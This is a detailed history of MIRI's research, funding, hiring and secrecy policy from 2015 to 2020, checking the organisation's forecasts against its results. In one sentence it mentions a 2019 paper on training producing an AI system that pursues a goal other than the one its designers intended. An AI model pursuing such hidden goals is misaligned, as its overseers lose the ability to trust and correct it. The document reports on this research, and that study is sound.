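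Garrabrant, whom MIRI found through its 2015 summer fellows programme, was also the only full-time researcher it hired that year beyond those it could already afford. The summer donations added little to MIRI's headcount, but if MIRI was right about logical induction, that one hire was very valuable.

### What Open Philanthropy thought

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results, all from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, reviewed four of the results. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, so only technical adviser Paul Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it, based on a presentation.

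Their verdict was much harsher than MIRI's own grades. Most reviewers thought the papers took some skill but were not impressive. The advisers thought a bright graduate student might produce the combined results in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover, a program for checking proofs, which its outside reviewer admired. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and more tentatively that other lines of research would do more to reduce the risks. Its advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

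Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. The larger grant would have paid for four to six more researchers, enough to take MIRI past ten. Open Philanthropy made the smaller grant because it was unsure of its own judgement, wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and thought MIRI's early work had helped to define the problem.

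Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms of individual papers. He traced the larger disagreement to his beliefs that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people build first.

He also published predictions that he had sent to Open Philanthropy before the reviews began. He expected most outside reviewers to find the two papers on logical uncertainty "meh", and they did. He was less accurate about the theorem-prover paper. He gave it only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found gaps in a central proof, which Taylor then had to clarify. These predictions are more useful than the progress grades because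 someone outside MIRI had them before the results came in.

Commenting on the appeal that MIRI (2016) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argued that weak research was a likelier explanation for the reviewers' unfavourable assessment than a misunderstanding of MIRI. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent about 100 hours on its agenda, so Lewis doubted that MIRI could hope for a fairer hearing. Soares blamed himself for answering Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. By then Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable.

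Lewis lost, and the $1,000 went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). A main reason it gave was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is evidence for MIRI's high opinion of logical induction, though it rests heavily on one anonymous reviewer.

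Bourgon told MIRI's supporters about the 2016 verdict in his annual review, describing the reviews as "generally quite critical of our work". He did not change any of MIRI's own grades in response.

### The money

MIRI raised $1,584,109 in 2015, 28% more than in 2014, even though Thiel had stopped giving. The winter drive contributed $328,148. This exceeded MIRI's first target, $150,000 to keep going as it was, but fell short of its second, $450,000 to be more confident of sustaining its growth.

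In January 2016 MIRI set itself the more important goal of taking in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, which it would need to sustain a team of about ten.

MIRI ran only one fundraiser in 2016, in September and October, with targets of $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million. It raised about $590,000, which was $160,000 short of the lowest target. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares guessed that many donors were waiting until the end of the year. He warned that MIRI could not afford three-month trials for all the candidates it wanted to try, and that it would have to hire much more slowly if the $160,000 gap remained. The problem in September had been different, as MIRI had underspent because it hired too few people.

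His guess was right. MIRI received about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when it was running winter drives. By 22 December it had reached the $750,000 target, about seven weeks late.

MIRI had always expected some money outside the autumn drive, so a total that includes December gifts may be better compared with its forecast for the whole year than with the drive's target. It had predicted that the drive would bring in about four-fifths of its donations, which implies roughly $940,000 over the year to September 2017 if the drive had reached $750,000. The drive and the December gifts together came to about $1.03 million, although some of those gifts may have been pledges that MIRI had already counted.

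MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, reaching its $2 million goal ahead of time. Bourgon called this a "preliminary fulfillment" that depended on MIRI sustaining that level of fundraising. He was right to be cautious, because $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $300,000 from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson made up 35% of the total. Without them MIRI would have raised about $1.49 million, slightly less than in 2015, although the 2015 total also included a one-off gift of $219,000.

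## 2017 to 2020: faster hiring, unpublished research and a change of course

### Ten researchers, counting engineers

In March 2017 Bourgon forecast that MIRI would have ten researchers within three or four months. The next month, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced two new research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, and said MIRI had more candidates in the pipeline.

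People were also leaving MIRI. In a footnote to its December fundraiser post, MIRI (2017) told donors that, because of high turnover, it had added fewer people on net than it had budgeted for. Almost a year later, in its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) reported that the researchers on its machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Bourgon mentioned this only to explain why MIRI had spent less than it forecast, and he didn't say who they were or how many.

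He also didn't say whether MIRI had reached ten. Its later figures imply it had about 11 research staff at the end of 2017, but these probably include two software engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, whom it hired that year. On that count, MIRI met its 2015 goal about 18 months late, with a different mix of people than it had described to donors.

Work on the machine learning agenda dwindled after its researchers left. Bourgon explained that it had proved "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research. But in April 2017 MIRI had said its senior staff now thought that very capable AI might arrive sooner and so might resemble existing machine learning systems, which would seem to be a reason to put more effort into the agenda. Larks, who reviews AI safety groups for donors each year, had thought the 2016 turn towards machine learning was a mistake. In *2018 AI Safety Literature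 Review and Charity* (2018), Larks found that the turn had changed MIRI's published work less than expected.

### The two-year hiring plan

In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring "around ten new research staff over the next two years", mostly software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and then stop. Now it wanted to test ideas in code, and it expected good engineers to be easier to find than researchers who could work independently.

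The winter fundraiser had three targets. With $625,000, MIRI could carry out its hiring plan for 2018, and with $850,000, its plan for both years. With $1.25 million, it could pay new researchers more, or hire about twice as fast if recruiting went better than expected. Donors passed all three targets, and Bourgon reported that more than 300 of them had given just over $2.5 million. MIRI raised $5.85 million in all of 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. A lack of money therefore cannot explain any shortfall in hiring.

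Hiring was slow at first. In November 2018, nearly halfway through the period, MIRI (2018) had added two people and still called ten "a doable (though ambitious) goal". Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell, joined soon afterwards. In the review of 2018, MIRI counted three new research staff. Bourgon now thought that six to eight by the end of 2019 was most likely, but that nine or ten was still possible.

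MIRI (2019) reported in December 2019 that it was "up eight research staff". A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February, bringing the team to 20. Eight is at the top of Bourgon's revised range and a little short of the original goal. Read strictly, that goal was partly met, although a generous reader could count eight as "around ten".

The count is hard to verify. The total of 20 includes someone on a six-month trial. "Up eight" suggests a net increase, so MIRI may have hired ten or more people and lost some of them, but its hiring updates from these two years name nobody who left. The lists of new staff also differ. In September 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, while the review of that year lists Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett. Shlegeris may have started before the plan did, but he isn't on Bourgon's list for 2017 either.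 Even with Shlegeris, MIRI's posts name only seven people who had joined by the end of 2019.

MIRI still came much closer to this plan than to its 2015 plan. Its new way of recruiting probably helped. With CFAR, it ran eight short workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists in 2018 and eight more in 2019, and paid all the participants' expenses. Only one participant from the 2018 workshops had joined full-time by May 2019, but by the end of that year Bourgon described the workshops as the usual source of MIRI's hires and job trials.

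### Spending above forecast

MIRI's budget forecasts were much less accurate than its hiring forecasts.

| Year | MIRI's central forecasts, with the date of each | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.25 million (April 2017); $1.9 million (December 2017) | Just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017); $3.5 million (November 2018) | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017); $4.8 million (November 2018) | About $6 million |
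| 2020 | $6.8 million (December 2019) | Slightly above $7.4 million |

The spending figures for 2019 and 2020 are estimates that Bourgon gave in December of each year.

In December 2017, MIRI told donors that hiring about ten people would mean a budget of $3.5 million in 2019. It added eight people and spent about 70% more than that budget.

Bourgon explained the 2018 overspend well. MIRI had received far more money than it expected and had found uses for it. It spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office, $170,000 on internships and $54,000 on grants to people retraining for AI safety work. It also ran more workshops and raised some salaries that were well below market rates. These are sensible uses of a windfall. The third fundraising target had mentioned higher pay, though only for new researchers.

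Bourgon explained much less about 2019. In November 2018 he had forecast spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million for the year and said that nearly all the uncertainty came from how many researchers MIRI would hire. MIRI spent more than that, even though it hired no more than it had hoped to. The forecast left out the one-off costs of moving office, which may account for some of the difference. Bourgon acknowledged the miss in a footnote in December 2019, adding that spending was in line with the higher end of MIRI's internal estimates from early that year. He had not given donors those estimates in the review he published on 31 May.

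MIRI aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next. The first target of its 2018 fundraiser, $500,000, would cover its central spending forecast for 2019, and the second, $1.2 million, would cover the top of the forecast range. The fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, meeting the first target but falling about $253,000 short of the second. MIRI's fundraising total for 2018 was just over $5.1 million, which was enough for the budget it had forecast for 2019 but not for what it spent that year.

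In December 2019 MIRI asked for $1 million, which would let it start 2020 with 15 to 18 months of runway. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), posted a year later, does not mention that goal. Bourgon listed about $6.4 million in support for the year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. The total was about $1 million less than MIRI expected to spend. He attributed most of the overspend in 2020 to moving staff out of Berkeley and other COVID-19 precautions.

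### The decision to keep research private

MIRI told supporters in April 2017 that it would keep some exploratory work private "at least through late 2017" and then decide how to continue. In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would now keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

He described the private research only in outline. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to a system to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system whose workings nobody understands. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align with human aims. It did not expect to match the speed or efficiency of existing methods. Its researchers were building software to test their ideas, much of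 it in Haskell. They often drew on type theory, a field in which MIRI had failed to fill a post in 2015 and 2016.

Soares called the purpose of all this "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which other scientists could do little with until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. Soares thought outsiders would get just as little from MIRI's half-finished ideas, and that writing them up would take time from research.

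His other main reason was safety. Some discoveries make a method more reliable without making it more powerful. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the largest possible error in a calculation but doesn't speed it up. Others, such as probability theory, later help people build powerful learning systems. Soares could not tell in advance which kind MIRI's discoveries would be. He said researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

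The safety argument is weaker if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to affect how people build it. Soares acknowledged this and replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if they had little time. This is reasonable, but it supports caution about particular results better than privacy as the default. The case for that default depends more on his claim that researchers think better in private, and his only evidence for this was their own reports.

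He said he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less outside criticism, and would find it harder to raise money because donors could see less of its work. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, partly because it was less short of funds. The 2017 donations therefore helped make possible a policy that made it harder for donors to judge what they were funding.

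### What outsiders made of it

Some early reactions were favourable. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, called the step useful in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), if only because others could learn from its consequences. Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on Less Wrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, where a reader, Ben Pace, commented that he had been thinking about the value of focus and now found the policy "quite sensible".

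Larks was more troubled. Larks accepted that AI safety research might sometimes require secrecy, and did not want donors to push researchers into publishing something dangerous. But Larks also thought a group might publish nothing because it had produced nothing, enjoyed feeling that it had exciting secrets, or had something to hide, and donors could not tell these cases apart. Larks suggested that large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to others, but saw no sign in 2018 that MIRI had arranged this.

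Larks repeated the objection a year later, and several readers answered it on Less Wrong. One said that few outsiders had checked MIRI's research when it was public, and that those who did were often unconvinced, so donors had lost little. A MIRI-funded researcher argued that people could judge an organisation by what it did publish, even if it withheld other work.

The first reply understates the loss. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's research and then given MIRI a large grant because of logical induction. An outside expert can still review private work if MIRI agrees to show it, but other donors then have to trust both the expert and MIRI's choice of what to show. The second reply is fair, but it gives donors no way to judge the private research, which MIRI was presenting as the main reason to expand.

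### The end of the research predictions

The new policy also ended MIRI's most useful form of self-assessment. Soares had promised to publish his research predictions early in the year, and MIRI published them in April 2017. He expected fewer new public results than in the previous two years.

Garrabrant had reorganised the research areas before Bourgon reported on them. MIRI no longer separately graded error tolerance and value specification, where it had fallen short in 2016. Most of that work now came under "robust delegation", which also covered trust in successor systems. MIRI graded its progress as matching its predictions in two areas and as far better than predicted in robust delegation. Bourgon's review also wrongly gives two of the predictions for 2016 as "modest", when MIRI had earlier listed one as "sizable" and the other as "limited". This looks like a copying mistake, since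 one error makes MIRI's progress look better against the prediction and the other makes it look worse.

Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018. He later graded progress in five areas, and two grades matched his predictions while three were lower. Bourgon pointed out that MIRI had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected, so the grades reflected little of its research as a whole. MIRI would therefore make no new predictions for 2019. This follows from the policy, but MIRI could have graded its private work without describing it. Readers would have had to take those grades on trust, as they largely did already.

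MIRI gave donors only general impressions of its private research. Bourgon called progress in 2018 "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations" but also significantly slower than MIRI would have liked. Almost any result would seem to fit at least one of those descriptions. Soares was clearer in December 2019, when he said that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, though he expected some "reasonably soon".

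MIRI's promises of particular papers could still be checked. In November 2018 it listed two as forthcoming. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, appeared in 2019. It considers how training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it on, and MIRI said it had started useful discussions across the field. The other paper, by Soares, was about "tiling agents", systems that can trust successors like themselves. In September 2018 MIRI had expected to describe this work later that year, and in May 2019 it still called the paper forthcoming. MIRI did not include it in the lists of publications it gave donors in December 2019 and December 2020.

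The reviews were late. The review of 2017 came out in November 2018, with an apology. Bourgon said he had wanted to wait until he could refer readers to Soares's explanation of the new research. He promised the review of 2018 by the end of March 2019 and published it two months late. It was the last such review, and the next entry in MIRI's list of strategy posts is the December 2020 update. The 2019 fundraiser post gave donors some account of that year. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the 2020 update as a review of the past year, but the update is much less complete than the old reviews.

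### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Two years earlier he had written that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and others still had some hope for the theory, but the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He thought it better to look for something with a real chance of succeeding in time. MIRI's leaders had not become more hopeful about other groups' approaches and did not expect their next project to resemble those approaches.

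Soares deserves credit for saying this plainly when few outsiders could have found out for themselves. He had also given donors some warning a year earlier. But MIRI had kept the technical details private, so other researchers could not tell which of his three explanations was right or learn much from the failure.

Some of the staff who had worked on the project were leaving MIRI. Others were trying to rescue parts of it or moving to new experiments. Bourgon did not say how many people were in either group or how large the team now was. A year earlier he had expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021 and to run ten recruitment workshops in 2020, up from eight. He mentioned neither plan in the update. The pandemic would have been a good reason to cancel workshops, but he did not say whether MIRI had done so.

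MIRI continued its other research, including agent foundations. It singled out two new frameworks among its public work from 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

The update contains few plans that can be checked against what MIRI later did. MIRI might take in researchers with a variety of approaches, commit to a single new approach, or carry ideas from the failed project into something else. It was also thinking of leaving Berkeley, because many of its researchers had worked better in the rural areas where they had spent the pandemic. The only figure the update gave for the future was a 2021 budget of $6 million to $7.5 million. Bourgon said MIRI would wait to make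 its case to donors until its plans were "more solid".

In its 2024 strategy post, MIRI quoted Soares's verdict without softening it. It said it had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting the older research on a smaller scale, and that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It now hoped to persuade governments to agree to halt work on AI more capable than people, though it thought even this was very unlikely to succeed. The post contains no hiring target or deadlines, so donors to later appeals, such as MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, would have found much less in it to check than donors had in 2017.
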